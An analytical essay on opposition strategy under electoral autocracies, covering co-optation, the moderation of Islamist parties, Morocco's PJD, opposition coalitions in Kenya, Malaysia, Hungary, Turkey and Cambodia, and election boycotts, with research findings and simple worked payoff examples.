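Kavasoglu studied a wider range of countries, covering 316 opposition parties in 63 electoral autocracies between 1970 and 2019. Each party had won more than 5% of the vote. He counted a party as co-opted if, during a parliamentary term, it joined the ruler's electoral coalition, took a cabinet post, informally backed the ruler's re-election or supported most of the government's policies. By this broader definition, parties were co-opted in 233 of 586 cases, or 40%.

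Parties were co-opted less often if they had extensive local organizations or gave lower-ranking members a say in decisions. Both patterns were stronger when the party was further from the ruling party in its economic policies or its commitment to democracy. This makes sense if activists block deals, since they have more reason to object when they disagree more with the government.

Kavasoglu's data do not separate parties that refused from parties that got no offer. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because activists may leave after a party joins the government. He controls for how often each party had been co-opted before, but this solves only part of the problem. The last of his four criteria may also include parties that simply agreed with the government.

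A strong organization also has disadvantages. WFD's policy brief *Opposition strategies and electoral challenges under autocracy* warns that a visible organization makes a party an easier target for repression and co-optation. Party branches can stop a leader from making a deal with the regime, but police can also find and raid their offices more easily.

### Whether taking part makes radicals moderate

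Some rulers and foreign diplomats hope that taking part in legal politics will change what a party wants. According to the inclusion–moderation hypothesis, it makes radical parties more moderate. The hypothesis grew out of research on European socialist and Catholic parties, which became less radical as they competed for votes. Since the 1990s, scholars have tested it mostly on Islamist parties.

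Moderate behaviour means obeying the law, renouncing violence and working with other parties. Moderate beliefs include members accepting that opponents have as much right to govern as their own party. A party can change its behaviour without changing its beliefs, and the proposed causes of moderation affect the two differently.

One proposed cause of moderation is electoral competition. A party that wants to win needs voters beyond its core supporters, so it softens its programme. This incentive is weak in an autocracy where winning is impossible or dangerous. In Morocco's 2002 election, for example, the Islamist Justice and Development Party (PJD) ran in only 56 of 91 districts, which suggests it was not trying to win as many votes as it could.

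Fear of repression explains that choice better. Algeria's army had cancelled an election in 1992 after Islamists won the first round, and the party did not want to alarm Morocco's king. If fear is the only cause, the party should become bolder once the danger passes.

Learning should have more lasting effects. People who sit on committees with their opponents may discover that they agree on some things, or come to see compromise as legitimate.

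Jillian Schwedler's *Faith in Moderation* (2006) compares two Islamist parties that took part in legal politics, Jordan's Islamic Action Front and Yemen's Islah. She finds that the Front became more open to other points of view but Islah as a whole did not, so inclusion alone was not enough to produce this change. The Front's members debated whether their religion allowed each new step, such as working with leftists, and those debates changed what they considered acceptable. Islah was a looser alliance of tribal leaders, Muslim Brothers and hardline clerics. It was close to Yemen's president and could enjoy the benefits of participation without settling such questions.

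In *The Conditions of Islamist Moderation* (2006), Janine Clark found clear limits to the Front's moderation. The party worked with leftists and nationalists in a joint opposition committee, but only on matters it believed Islamic law left open. It would not compromise on honour killings, a wife's right to seek divorce or reserved seats for women in parliament. Schwedler and Clark partly disagree because Schwedler asks whether the Front came to accept a wider range of political action, while Clark asks whether cooperation changed its position on particular issues.

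The best evidence for learning comes from Egypt. In *The Path to Moderation* (2004), Carrie Wickham studied the Wasat party, which younger activists founded in 1996 after breaking with the Muslim Brotherhood. They had spent years working alongside secular colleagues, especially in professional associations for engineers, doctors and lawyers. Wickham argues that this experience changed their values, although they also had strategic reasons to moderate. But the authorities refused to license Wasat for 15 years, so its founders moderated without getting a legal party in return. Their departure may also have made the Brotherhood less moderate.

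Exclusion may sometimes moderate a party too. Francesco Cavatorta and Fabio Merone argue in *Moderation through Exclusion?* (2013) that Tunisia's Ennahda became more moderate during years of prison, exile and rejection by much of Tunisian society.

In *Muslim Reformers in Iran and Turkey* (2010), Güneş Murat Tezcür questions whether moderation helps democracy, arguing that a party committed to elections and legal methods may lose the ability to force change. Iran's reformists won the presidency in 1997 and parliament in 2000, but the Guardian Council, an unelected body that vets laws and candidates, blocked many of their bills. In 2004 it barred more than 2,000 candidates from the parliamentary election. President Mohammad Khatami's government protested but held the election anyway, and conservatives won.

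The reformists had supporters but were reluctant to call them onto the streets, so the Council risked little by ignoring them. In Buckles's model, too, a leader who cannot threaten to protest gets little from the ruler. However, the security forces had violently put down student protests in 1999, and bolder reformists might have gone to prison without winning anything. Tezcür's argument shows that moderation can hurt an opposition party, but not that confrontation would have worked better.

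### The fall and partial return of Morocco's PJD

A party that cooperates with the regime may also lose the trust of its own supporters. Morocco's PJD is the best-known case. It accepted the king's supremacy, won 107 seats in 2011 and led the government for the next ten years. In 2016 it won 125 of 395 seats. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, the regime did not welcome that victory, and its interior ministry had tried to help the rival Authenticity and Modernity Party (PAM).

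The PJD's leader, Abdelilah Benkirane, then spent five months trying to form a coalition. The king replaced him as prime minister with Saad-Eddine El Othmani, a more accommodating figure from the same party. El Othmani's government expanded teaching in French, legalized cannabis for medical and industrial use, and signed the agreement with Israel. All three decisions angered many PJD supporters. In September 2021 the party won 13 seats.

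Elcano Royal Institute's *The Moroccan elections of 2021* attributes the PJD's collapse to the party's subordination to the establishment around the palace. KAS, a German political foundation, describes Morocco as a system in which the monarchy dominates and consults parliament. On this view, the PJD took the blame for decisions it had little power to refuse.

The party's opponents had also changed the electoral rules. Moroccan districts have several seats, and a party wins one for each full quota of votes it receives. Leftover seats go to the parties with the most votes remaining. Officials calculated the quota from the votes cast until 2021, when the new law based it on all registered voters, including those who didn't vote.

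Suppose a district has four seats, 200,000 registered voters and 100,000 valid votes. The old quota is 25,000 and the new one is 50,000.

| Party | Votes | Seats under the old rule | Seats under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45,000 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 22,000 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 18,000 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 15,000 | 0 | 1 |

Under the old rule, party A wins one seat with a full quota and another with its remaining 20,000 votes. Under the new rule, nobody reaches the quota, so each of the four parties gets one seat. The change hurts large parties, of which the PJD had been the largest, mainly by taking away their second seat in a district. To fall to 13 seats, the PJD also had to lose its first seat almost everywhere. Its vote fell by about four-fifths, from roughly 1.6 million to 325,000, a drop that the new counting rule cannot explain.

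Money and official pressure may explain some of the lost votes. DW's *Moderate parties win big in Moroccan elections* (2021) reports that the PJD complained of serious irregularities and accused its rivals of buying votes. The winner was the National Rally of Independents (RNI), led by Aziz Akhannouch, a billionaire with close ties to the palace. Morocco held local and regional elections on the same day, which probably brought out more voters who follow local notables. The PJD lost most of its votes even though turnout rose from 43% in 2016 to 50.35%, according to figures in Trends MENA's *Islamists routed by liberal parties in Morocco*.

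The RNI had been a junior partner in the same government, so voters were not rejecting every party in it, even if they were tired of the government after ten years and a pandemic.

The September 2026 election helps show how much a party loses just by leading a Moroccan government. The RNI won 102 seats in 2021, according to Kasraoui's *General Elections* (2021), and Akhannouch became prime minister. Preliminary results in Xinhua's *Morocco's PAM wins parliamentary election* (2026) give the RNI 66 seats, a loss of about a third. The PAM, one of its coalition partners, came first with 97. In both 2021 and 2026, the prime minister's party lost heavily and a junior partner won.

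The PJD lost 90% of its seats in 2021, far more than the RNI lost five years later. If the RNI's loss is typical for a governing party, most of the PJD's fall needs another explanation. The rule change and the regime's hostility account for some of it, and a loss of trust probably accounts for much of the rest. The comparison is rough because the RNI was close to the palace and had a different kind of voter.

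The PJD won 54 seats in 2026 and came fourth, after five years in opposition and with Benkirane as its leader again. A loss of credibility may therefore not be permanent. But turnout dropped to 38%, according to The National's *Morocco’s PAM wins election as coalition talks loom* (2026). Low turnout favours a party whose remaining supporters are committed, so the rise in seats may overstate how many people trust the PJD again.

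Voters do not always punish parties for cooperating. *Why Vote for a Co-Opted Party* explains mathematically why voters may keep supporting a party that failed to stop the ruler from gaining power. A stronger ruler can punish any opposition politician more severely, so voters may see little point in replacing the party, presumably because its successor would face the same threats. The PJD's voters had other parties to choose from, but few were more independent of the palace.

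Fear of losing credibility can also discourage opposition parties from cooperating with one another. Hungary's Tisza party, for example, refused to ally with older opposition parties that many voters distrusted.

### What a party can gain by taking part

Parties that accept offers can argue that refusing also has drawbacks. A party outside government cannot pass laws, and its supporters may need help now. In Morocco, Benkirane's PJD-led government introduced payments for poor widows with children in 2014, although it also cut fuel subsidies. The party also gained experience, winning control of Casablanca, Rabat and several other large cities in 2015.

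Cooperation may also have protected the PJD. In July 2013, Egypt's army overthrew Mohamed Morsi, a president from the Muslim Brotherhood, and the new authorities killed hundreds of his supporters and banned the organization. The PJD, which was governing Morocco at the time, remained legal. The two cases differ in more than the parties' willingness to compromise, because the Moroccan king's authority was much more secure than Morsi's and the PJD never tried to take it from him. Still, the PJD could recover in 2026 only because it was allowed to compete.

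Time in government can prepare a party to defeat the ruler. Buckles notes that opposition leaders in Kenya, Senegal and Ukraine later won power after periods of cooperation. In his model, an opposition leader who expects a deal to weaken the ruler will accept a smaller offer now and fight the ruler later. Senegal's Abdoulaye Wade joined President Abdou Diouf's government twice in the 1990s, left both times, and beat him in the 2000 presidential election.

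## When opposition coalitions have beaten electoral autocracies

Wade needed help from other opposition leaders to beat Diouf in 2000. Diouf led the first round but fell short of a majority. *Presidential Succession and Democratic Transitions* (Baturo 2007) reports that the former minister Moustapha Niasse then backed Wade for the second round in return for a promise of the prime minister's post. Wade kept the promise but dismissed Niasse less than a year later.

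Senegal's first round showed the opposition parties which of them was strongest before they had to unite. Where there is only one round, parties have to settle this before the vote by forming a pre-electoral coalition, an agreement to share candidates, lists or a platform, and few manage it. CDDRL's *A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, a summary of research by the political scientist Oren Samet, counts 286 elections between 1990 and 2022 in which the same autocrat or party had ruled for at least ten years. Oppositions formed coalitions in 58 of them, and the ruler lost 28.

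### What the parties have to agree on

*Opposing Power* (Ong 2022) distinguishes two things a coalition can do: reduce the number of opposition candidates, so that they don't split the vote, and run a joint campaign. South Korea's opposition did neither in 1987, after huge protests had forced the military regime to allow a direct presidential election. The regime's candidate, Roh Tae Woo, won with 36.6%, against 28% for Kim Young Sam and 27% for Kim Dae Jung, who both ran for the opposition.

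An opposition coalition can back only one candidate for president, so every other opposition leader has to give up the chance to win the office. In a parliamentary election the parties can divide the districts among themselves, but local activists who have worked in a district for years may then have to make way for an outsider. In Egypt's 2005 election, many opposition candidates ignored their leaders' instructions to withdraw.

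The leaders who stand down usually want a share of power in return. This creates another commitment problem, because nobody can force a new president to hand over the ministries he promised, and he may need them to satisfy the army or his own backers. Parties sometimes publish their agreement, as Tanzania's opposition did in 2015, so that breaking it would at least be embarrassing.

Voters have to cooperate too. In Malaysia in 1999, the Democratic Action Party (DAP), which relied on Chinese and Indian voters, allied with an Islamist party. Many DAP supporters deserted it, and two of its main leaders lost their races. Suppose a ruler has 45% of the vote, party A has 30% and party B has 25%. If B withdraws in favour of A, the coalition needs more than 60% of B's voters to win if the rest stay at home, and more than 80% if the rest vote for the ruler.

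Ong argues that whether party leaders take on these difficulties depends largely on whether they believe that the ruler can be beaten and that they cannot beat him without each other. The table shows the choice facing a leader who values the presidency at 100 and has been offered a ministry worth 40 to stand down. He thinks there is a 70% chance of his ally keeping the promise, and he loses 3 by standing down because it angers his activists.

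| How the leader sees the election | His chance alone | Value of running | Coalition's chance | Value of standing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler is safe | 1% | 1 | 5% | −1.6 |
| The ruler is weak, and he could win alone | 25% | 25 | 60% | 13.8 |
| The ruler is weak, and he needs allies | 5% | 5 | 60% | 13.8 |

He stands down only in the last case. Even then, he would run if he thought he had only a 25% chance of getting the ministry, because standing down would be worth 3.

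Singapore's opposition resembles the first row, since its parties have never had a realistic chance of governing and have not built a full alliance. The two Kims resemble the second row, and the Philippines in 1985 resembles the third. An hour before the nomination deadline, Corazon Aquino and Salvador Laurel agreed to run against Ferdinand Marcos, with Laurel as Aquino's running mate. The electoral commission declared Marcos the winner in February 1986, although outside observers put Aquino ahead. Millions of people protested, the army changed sides and Marcos fled.

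Ong's theory is hard to test because nobody can observe beliefs directly. A politician who refused to stand down may later say that he expected to win, whether or not that is true. Party organization may also matter. *Pre-Electoral Coalitions in Electoral Autocracies*, which covers elections from 1970 to 2019, finds that parties with very different ideologies can reach agreement only if each is internally cohesive. A strong organization can make a party harder for the ruler to co-opt, as Buckles and Kavasoglu found, and also easier for other opposition parties to work with.

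### How often coalitions win

Howard and Roessler (2006) made the best-known statistical case for coalitions in *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*. They studied 50 elections held between 1990 and 2002, excluding those in which the winner took more than 70% of the vote, to see which led to a "liberalizing electoral outcome", meaning a clear improvement that year in two standard ratings of democracy. Of the explanations they tested, they put most weight on opposition leaders' decision to form a coalition. Baturo later extended the data to 90 presidential elections and also found that a united opposition made such an outcome more likely.

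A more recent Carnegie Endowment study, *Bet on Big-Tent Opposition Electoral Coalitions to Defeat Democratic Backsliding* (Feldman and McCoy 2024), covers 80 elections between 2013 and mid-2023 in which the incumbent leader or party had presided over a decline in democracy. A full coalition had to include a significant share of the opposition and be unusual in some way, for example by joining parties that were normally hostile to each other. Oppositions won 50% of elections with full coalitions, 13% with partial ones and 23% with none.

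These figures do not show that forming a full coalition doubles an opposition's chances, because the sample includes established democracies such as the United States in 2020, where beating an incumbent is much easier than in Belarus. Oppositions also choose when to unite. Wahman (2012), in *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election*, studied 251 authoritarian elections in 86 countries and found that coalitions were more likely when the opposition had a realistic chance of winning.

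If oppositions unite more often against weak rulers, that alone could produce a large gap in success rates between united and divided oppositions. Suppose that in 100 elections, 40 weak rulers each have a 50% chance of losing and 60 strong rulers each have a 10% chance, whether or not the opposition unites. If oppositions unite against 30 of the weak rulers and 10 of the strong ones, united oppositions would be expected to win 16 of 40 elections, or 40%, and divided ones 10 of 60, or 17%. Uniting would appear to more than double the success rate even though it had no effect.

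There is also a bias that makes coalitions look less effective than they are. Feldman and McCoy found that oppositions often waited to unite until democracy had badly deteriorated. They formed full coalitions in about a tenth of the elections where the decline was mild and a third of those where it was severe. No opposition won in the severe cases, united or not. Where the decline was mild or moderate, full coalitions won about three times as often as oppositions without one. The poor record of partial coalitions may have a similar cause, because they were also common in the severe cases. Some were probably failed attempts at a full coalition, which suggests that the parties had quarrelled.

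Results also vary by region. *Do Electoral Coalitions Facilitate Democratic Consolidation in Africa?* finds that opposition coalitions in Africa's electoral democracies have rarely defeated incumbents since 2000. Even when a coalition wins, the new government may keep its predecessor's methods. Wahman concludes that coalitions help oppositions win office, but that their effect on democracy is short-lived and occurs mostly where the opposition won.

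### Kenya in 2002

President Daniel arap Moi of Kenya won multiparty elections in 1992 and 1997 with about 36% and 40% of the vote, because several opponents split the rest. In 1997 the four strongest opponents together won about 58%.

Moi then co-opted one of the four, Raila Odinga, who joined the cabinet in 2001 and merged his party with Moi's Kenya African National Union (KANU) in March 2002. The constitution barred Moi from running again, and Odinga was one of several KANU politicians who hoped to succeed him. But in mid-2002 Moi chose Uhuru Kenyatta, the inexperienced son of Kenya's first president.

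Meanwhile, the other three, Mwai Kibaki, Michael Wamalwa and Charity Ngilu, had formed an alliance and agreed on Kibaki as their candidate. In October, Odinga left KANU with other senior figures, including George Saitoti, whom Moi had recently dismissed as vice-president. Odinga endorsed Kibaki at a rally in Nairobi, which settled the choice of a joint candidate. The two groups formed the National Rainbow Coalition and signed a power-sharing memorandum. Odinga's side understood this to mean that it would get half the cabinet and that he would take a new post of prime minister.

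Kibaki was badly hurt in a car crash in early December, and Odinga led much of the remaining campaign. On 27 December, Kibaki won 61% of the vote to Kenyatta's 30%, and Moi accepted the result. The coalition took 125 of the 210 elected seats in parliament.

Kibaki's share was close to the main opposition candidates' combined share in 1997, which suggests that uniting made the difference, though Moi's absence may have mattered just as much. Baturo notes that it split KANU over who should succeed him and made the party's leaders less willing to spend heavily on the campaign. In the 90 elections Baturo studied, democracy ratings improved in 52% of those where the sitting president did not run, compared with 12% of those where he did. After allowing for opposition unity, economic growth and other differences, replacing the president with a chosen successor raised the probability of improvement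 by about 35 percentage points. The increase was only 13 points where a hegemonic party could manage the succession.

A president who respects a term limit may already be governing a more open country, as Baturo acknowledges. Civil liberties were better before elections in which the incumbent did not run. Still, Kenya shows one way an open succession helps coalitions. Moi could nominate only one successor, and the people he passed over had followers, money and a new reason to join his opponents.

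The coalition did not last. Kibaki's allies took more of the important posts than Odinga's side expected, and Odinga never became prime minister in that government. In 2005 he campaigned successfully against Kibaki's draft constitution, and Kibaki dropped him and his allies from the cabinet. They ran against each other in 2007, and violence after the disputed election killed more than 1,000 people.

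### Malaysia in 2018

In Malaysia, the Barisan Nasional coalition and its predecessor had governed since independence in 1957. Barisan's leading party, the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), appealed to the Malay majority. To win, the opposition needed rural Malays as well as the urban Chinese and Indian voters of the Democratic Action Party (DAP).

Malaysia's opposition came close to beating the ruling Barisan Nasional coalition in 2013, when an alliance of the Democratic Action Party (DAP), the Islamist party PAS and Anwar Ibrahim's People's Justice Party won 51% of the vote. But the alliance got only 89 of 222 seats, partly because Barisan was strongest in rural districts with fewer voters. It collapsed in 2015, when PAS and the DAP quarrelled over Islamic criminal law. Anwar was back in prison by then, after a sodomy conviction that his supporters considered politically motivated.

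That July, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that investigators had traced almost $700 million to accounts belonging to the prime minister, Najib Razak. The money was apparently linked to 1MDB, a state investment fund. Najib denied wrongdoing and dismissed his deputy, Muhyiddin Yassin, who had criticized his handling of the affair. In 2016 Muhyiddin founded a new Malay party, Bersatu, with Mahathir Mohamad, who had been prime minister from 1981 to 2003.

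Mahathir was an awkward ally because he had dismissed Anwar as his deputy in 1998, and Anwar had then spent six years in prison. But rural Malays who would never trust the DAP might trust Mahathir, and his new party had almost no seats or organization. Each side therefore needed the other, as Ong's theory requires. The scandal also made Najib look vulnerable.

In January 2018 their coalition, Pakatan Harapan, chose Mahathir as its candidate for prime minister and Anwar's wife, Wan Azizah Wan Ismail, as his deputy. If they won, they would seek a royal pardon for Anwar, and Mahathir would later hand over the premiership to him. The parties also divided the 165 districts of peninsular Malaysia. Bersatu got 52, Anwar's party 51, the DAP 35 and Amanah, a breakaway from PAS, 27. The DAP gave up its familiar rocket symbol there so that all four would share one logo on the ballot.

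On 9 May, Pakatan and an ally in the state of Sabah won 121 seats to Barisan's 79. Mahathir became prime minister the next day, and the king pardoned Anwar within a week.

The coalition that won Malaysia's 2018 election was narrower than the one that lost in 2013, because PAS ran on its own, winning 18 seats. Pakatan and its Sabah ally also won a smaller share of the vote, about 48%, but Barisan's share fell much further, from 47% to 34%, after the 1MDB scandal and an unpopular sales tax. Bersatu won only 13 of the 52 districts it contested, so Mahathir may have helped more by reassuring Malay voters about the coalition as a whole than by attracting them to his own party. PAS probably also took some votes from Barisan. The case is good evidence that former enemies can share out candidates and offices, but it gives little support to the idea that the broadest coalition does best.

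Mahathir never handed over the premiership to Anwar, and they had not set a firm date in advance. In February 2020, after Pakatan had governed for 22 months, Muhyiddin took most of Bersatu out of the coalition and became prime minister with the support of UMNO and PAS.

### Why coalitions lost in Hungary and Turkey

Şar and Ayan Musil argue that oppositions can beat such regimes without a broad coalition. In Hungary, six parties united against Viktor Orbán in 2022 and lost badly. In 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party ran alone and defeated him, winning enough seats to change the constitution. In Turkey, a broad alliance behind Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu lost to President Erdoğan in May 2023. In March 2024, Kılıçdaroğlu's party, the CHP, ran by itself in nearly all of the local elections and won nationwide.

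Şar and Ayan Musil attribute the coalitions' defeats partly to fights over strategy. Turkey's alliance nearly split over Kılıçdaroğlu's candidacy because a nationalist partner thought the mayor of Istanbul or Ankara would be stronger. Hungary's parties held a primary, and two mayors argued until days before the runoff about which of them should withdraw. The winner, Péter Márki-Zay, had no large party of his own. Dudlák (2026) argues in *Coordination Under Constraint* that Márki-Zay then depended on the resources of the coalition's two biggest parties, which limited his freedom. Tisza and the CHP avoided such bargaining and could run disciplined campaigns.

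The coalitions also drove some voters away. In Hungary, the formerly far-right Jobbik lost supporters to a more radical rival when it joined the left. Orbán could campaign against Ferenc Gyurcsány, an unpopular former prime minister whose party was in the coalition. In Turkey, secular voters found religious conservatives on the CHP's parliamentary lists, and the alliance's search for Kurdish support pushed some nationalists towards a protest party. By 2024 the main pro-Kurdish party was running its own candidates in most places, so Erdoğan could less easily attack the opposition for seeking Kurdish support. In Hungary, Magyar was a conservative who had himself denounced Gyurcsány's party.

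Finally, Şar and Ayan Musil think the coalitions failed to convince voters that they could govern. Turkey's alliance produced a programme with some 2,000 goals and no simple message. Márki-Zay suggested that Hungary might send military support to Ukraine, which let Orbán present him as a danger to peace. The CHP, by contrast, could point to services its mayors had delivered, and Tisza's orderly campaign made it look ready for office.

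These reasons explain the two defeats fairly well, but other things also changed between the elections. Hungary's economy deteriorated after 2022. Annual inflation passed 25% in early 2023, and weak growth followed. In Turkey, inflation was already above 40% when Erdoğan won in 2023, so a bad economy was not enough to defeat him. By March 2024, inflation was closer to 70%, and retirees were especially angry about their pensions.

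Cross-national evidence does not strongly link defeat to the economy either. Across 103 elections in which the incumbent had been weakening democracy, slower growth was associated with defeat in democracies, but not clearly in autocracies. Incumbents were more likely to lose if their attacks on democracy had been highly visible, or if courts and legislatures could still restrain them. Protest and polarization did not predict defeat. More popular incumbents tended to make the visible attacks, so these did not seem to be acts of desperation by unpopular leaders. But only 49 of the elections were in autocracies, and other differences between the countries could explain some of the results.

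Scandal is a stronger rival explanation in Hungary. In early 2024 it emerged that the president had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. The president and the former justice minister, Magyar's ex-wife, left politics, and Magyar broke publicly with the government. Talking Points Memo's *Three Lessons From Hungary on How to Beat Competitive Authoritarianism* (2026) calls the combination of a weak economy, repeated scandals and a skilled challenger a "perfect storm". The 2022 coalition had none of these advantages, and it ran weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, when Orbán could promise safety.

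Magyar was an insider, like the defectors in Kenya and Malaysia. In Sri Lanka in 2015, the health minister, Maithripala Sirisena, left the government and beat President Mahinda Rajapaksa with a broad coalition. Perry World House's *Fracturing Authoritarian Coalitions*, a brief from a workshop of democracy scholars, recommends giving political support to defectors from a ruling coalition. Defectors do not always bring voters with them, though. Turkey's losing alliance in 2023 included a former prime minister and a former economy minister from Erdoğan's own party, and the CHP won the next year without relying on either. In Hungary, the advantages of running as a single party cannot be separated from those of having Magyar as its leader.

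Tisza's organization also mattered. Magyar campaigned for almost two years, including in small towns where Orbán had been strongest. Stanford FSI, a research institute, emphasizes the role of the Tisza Islands, local supporter groups whose number grew from zero to more than 2,500 in 18 months. It argues that neither Orbán's unpopularity nor Magyar's charisma can explain how the party built such a campaign so quickly. A coalition could have built similar groups, but its parties would have had to agree on who controlled them.

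Hungary's EU membership probably helped keep Magyar out of prison, as Şar and Ayan Musil argue. But it cannot explain why he won when the coalition had lost, because Hungary was in the EU during both elections.

Another weakness of the Turkish comparison is that the 2023 election decided who would be president, while the 2024 elections chose mayors and councils, so people could punish Erdoğan's party without removing him. Some of his religious supporters switched to a small Islamist party, and others stayed at home. Coordinated oppositions had already won Istanbul, Ankara and Budapest in the local elections of 2019, although the CHP's solo victory in 2024 was larger.

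In both countries, the single-party victory depended on opposition voters uniting behind one party without an alliance between the parties. Many supporters of smaller Turkish parties decided that only the CHP could beat Erdoğan's candidates. Hungarians made a similar choice, and Momentum, one of the six parties in the 2022 coalition, decided not to run. These cases suggest that voters can sometimes concentrate the opposition vote more effectively than party leaders can, at least when one party is clearly ahead and the failure of an earlier coalition has discredited its rivals.

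### When the opposition almost wins

A coalition that makes victory possible also makes a narrow defeat more likely. Samet (2024), in *When you come at the king*, calls such a defeat a "nearly stunning election". The ruler has learned that the opposition could beat him, and he still controls the police, the courts and the election commission, so he may make sure the next election is not close.

In Samet's data, coalitions won a median of 36% of the vote, compared with 13% for parties running alone. When the ruler stayed in power, democracy tended to improve somewhat after a moderately strong opposition result, but it declined sharply when the opposition's share approached 50%, and the damage lasted at least into the medium term. These close results were less strongly linked to repression and election fraud specifically, perhaps because rulers have other options, such as keeping opponents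 off state media. Part of the pattern could also reflect the kind of ruler who survives a close election, since one who cheats to turn a defeat into a narrow victory was probably ready to use harsher methods anyway.

Cambodia is Samet's main case. Prime Minister Hun Sen had held power since 1985 and worked to keep his opponents divided. In the 2008 election, the strongest opposition party won only 22% of the vote. In 2012, the two largest opposition parties merged to form the Cambodia National Rescue Party (CNRP). Hun Sen was confident enough to let one of its leaders, Sam Rainsy, return from exile with a pardon shortly before the July 2013 election.

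The result shocked the government. According to *Reassessing Cambodia’s Patronage System(s) and the End of Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020), the ruling party claimed 49% of the vote to the CNRP's 44%. World Politics Review (2015) reports that the ruling party lost 22 seats while the CNRP won 55 of parliament's 123. The CNRP alleged fraud, refused to take its seats and held mass protests. The security forces used violence against the demonstrators. Hun Sen also made concessions, including a reform of the election commission, and the crisis passed.

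For a while the opposition seemed to have gained from coming close to winning. Then, in 2015, members of Hun Sen's bodyguard beat two opposition legislators outside parliament, and the government withdrew Rainsy's pardon. A government-commissioned survey found that the CNRP had become more popular since 2013, and the party did well again in the local elections of June 2017. That September the police arrested its leader, Kem Sokha, for treason. In November the Supreme Court dissolved the party, and in 2018 Hun Sen's party won every seat in parliament.

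The crackdown was harshest in 2017, four years after the opposition's narrow loss, when Hun Sen had new evidence that he might lose the next election. Chinese aid and investment had also made him less dependent on Western governments that might punish him. The ban probably would not have happened without the close result in 2013, but that result did not make it inevitable.

Whether uniting is worth the risk depends on how much it raises an opposition's chance of winning outright, and Samet does not conclude that oppositions should stay divided. Suppose an opposition values victory at 100 and a crackdown after a near miss at −40. If it stays divided, it has a 5% chance of each, for an average gain of 3. If uniting gives it a 30% chance of victory and a 40% chance of a near miss, its average gain is 14. If uniting raises its chance of victory to only 10%, with the same chance of a near miss,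 it loses 6 on average. An opposition does not control how many people vote for it, so it cannot choose to win just enough votes to earn concessions without frightening the ruler.

Parties that run alone can also face this danger. Erdoğan's government jailed İmamoğlu a year after the CHP won local elections on its own. But when a single party had a very large lead over Orbán, he conceded before officials had counted half the votes.

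## Boycotting elections or taking part

An opposition facing an unfair election can run, alone or in a coalition, or it can boycott. In a boycott, parties that could legally run refuse to, and they usually ask their supporters not to vote.

An opposition that runs can win seats even when the ruler is certain to keep power, and its members of parliament can delay bills and question ministers. A campaign also trains activists, and party agents at polling stations can collect evidence of fraud. CDDRL's *Resisting Electoral Authoritarianism* points out that rulers sometimes misjudge their popularity and lose, a chance the opposition gives up if it boycotts. But taking part also helps the ruler present his victory as legitimate. *Perversity, futility, complicity* (2026), a paper on the ethics of this choice, concludes that taking part is usually permissible, although those who do it often dirty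 their hands.

A boycott denies the ruler some of that legitimacy. Inclusive Peace's *Opposition Political Parties in Authoritarian Contexts* (2024) adds that a boycott spares candidates and supporters the danger of exposing themselves, and saves money the party would have spent on a hopeless campaign. But the party gives up its offices, usually for several years.

### How a ruler splits a boycott

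A boycott is much weaker if some opposition parties run, because the ruler can then point to a contested election. Suppose three equal parties would win 10 seats each if they all ran. If they all boycott, there is a 40% chance that protests and foreign pressure will force a fairer election, in which each would win 30. A joint boycott therefore wins each party an average of 12 seats, two more than running.

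But if one party runs while the others boycott, it gains some of their voters and wins 20 seats, and the chance of a new election falls to 10%. The two boycotting parties can then expect only 3 seats each, so they have a reason to run as well. The ruler can start this process by offering one party something extra, such as ministries.

Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, split the opposition before the January 2014 election. Her main rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, refused to run, and the leader of the smaller Jatiya Party, Hossain Mohammad Ershad, said he would not run either. Security officers took him to a military hospital, and his wife led a faction that stayed in the race. The Jatiya Party won 34 seats and became the official opposition, but some of its members became ministers. *Shifting Tides in South Asia* (2014) describes the result as a parliament with no opposition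 party.

In Togo in 2018, the Union of Forces for Change (UFC) held the opposition's places on the electoral commission. Gilchrist Olympio had kept control of the party after many members broke with him over his 2010 deal with the government. According to The Monkey Cage's *Why did 14 opposition parties just boycott Togo's legislative election* (2019), the UFC gave up those places only after voter registration had ended. An alliance of 14 other parties demanded a new registration and boycotted the election when the commission ignored them. Turnout was 59%, higher than the alliance had hoped. The ruling party kept 59 of its 62 seats, and the UFC became the largest opposition party in parliament.

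A ruler may not need to offer anything to break a boycott if the opposition parties distrust each other. Serbia's opposition agreed to boycott the 1997 parliamentary election, but one of its leaders, Vuk Drašković, decided the boycott was a plot to hurt his party. He ran while the others stayed out, and Slobodan Milošević's side won.

### How often boycotts work

Frankel (2010), in *Threaten but Participate*, reviewed 171 threatened and actual boycotts of national elections between 1990 and 2009. Only seven, or about 4%, ended well for the boycotting parties. In Iraq, for example, the main Sunni parties boycotted the election of January 2005. Sunni parties won 5 of 275 seats, which left them with little say over the new constitution. They ran in the December election that year and won 55.

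The 4% figure probably makes boycotts look worse than they are. The 171 cases include threats that parties never carried out, so the success rate for actual boycotts should be higher. Frankel also gives no comparable success rate for parties that ran, and they usually lose too, as Samet's count of elections under long-ruling autocrats showed.

Beaulieu (2014) examines whether boycotts lead to fairer election rules, using 765 elections in 118 developing countries from 1975 to 2006. In about 7% of these elections, most of the opposition boycotted. Democratic reform was more likely after a boycott that drew a reaction from abroad, such as criticism from a Western government or the European Union. Democracy was more likely to decline when a boycott's support was mainly domestic.

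Haiti's opposition boycotted the presidential election of November 2000, which Jean-Bertrand Aristide won. Donors kept their aid suspended, and in *Democratic Consequences of Electoral Protest* Beaulieu describes how the two sides eventually accepted terms that included a new election authority. The agreement did not end the conflict, and Aristide lost power in 2004. World Politics Review's *Egypt's Opposition Is Not the Typical Election Boycotter* lists Beaulieu's other examples of boycotts that produced reforms, including Equatorial Guinea in 1993. Such reforms can be small gains, since the same president still ruled Equatorial Guinea thirty years later.

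Foreign attention may also go to countries where reform was already likely, or where an election was especially bad. Kelley (2011), in *Do International Election Monitors Increase or Decrease Opposition Boycotts?*, finds that boycotts are twice as common when monitors are present, and attributes this to which elections monitors choose to attend. The sociologist Michael Biggs objects that Beaulieu treats each election as a separate event, even though the data include about six elections per country and both sides remember the previous one.

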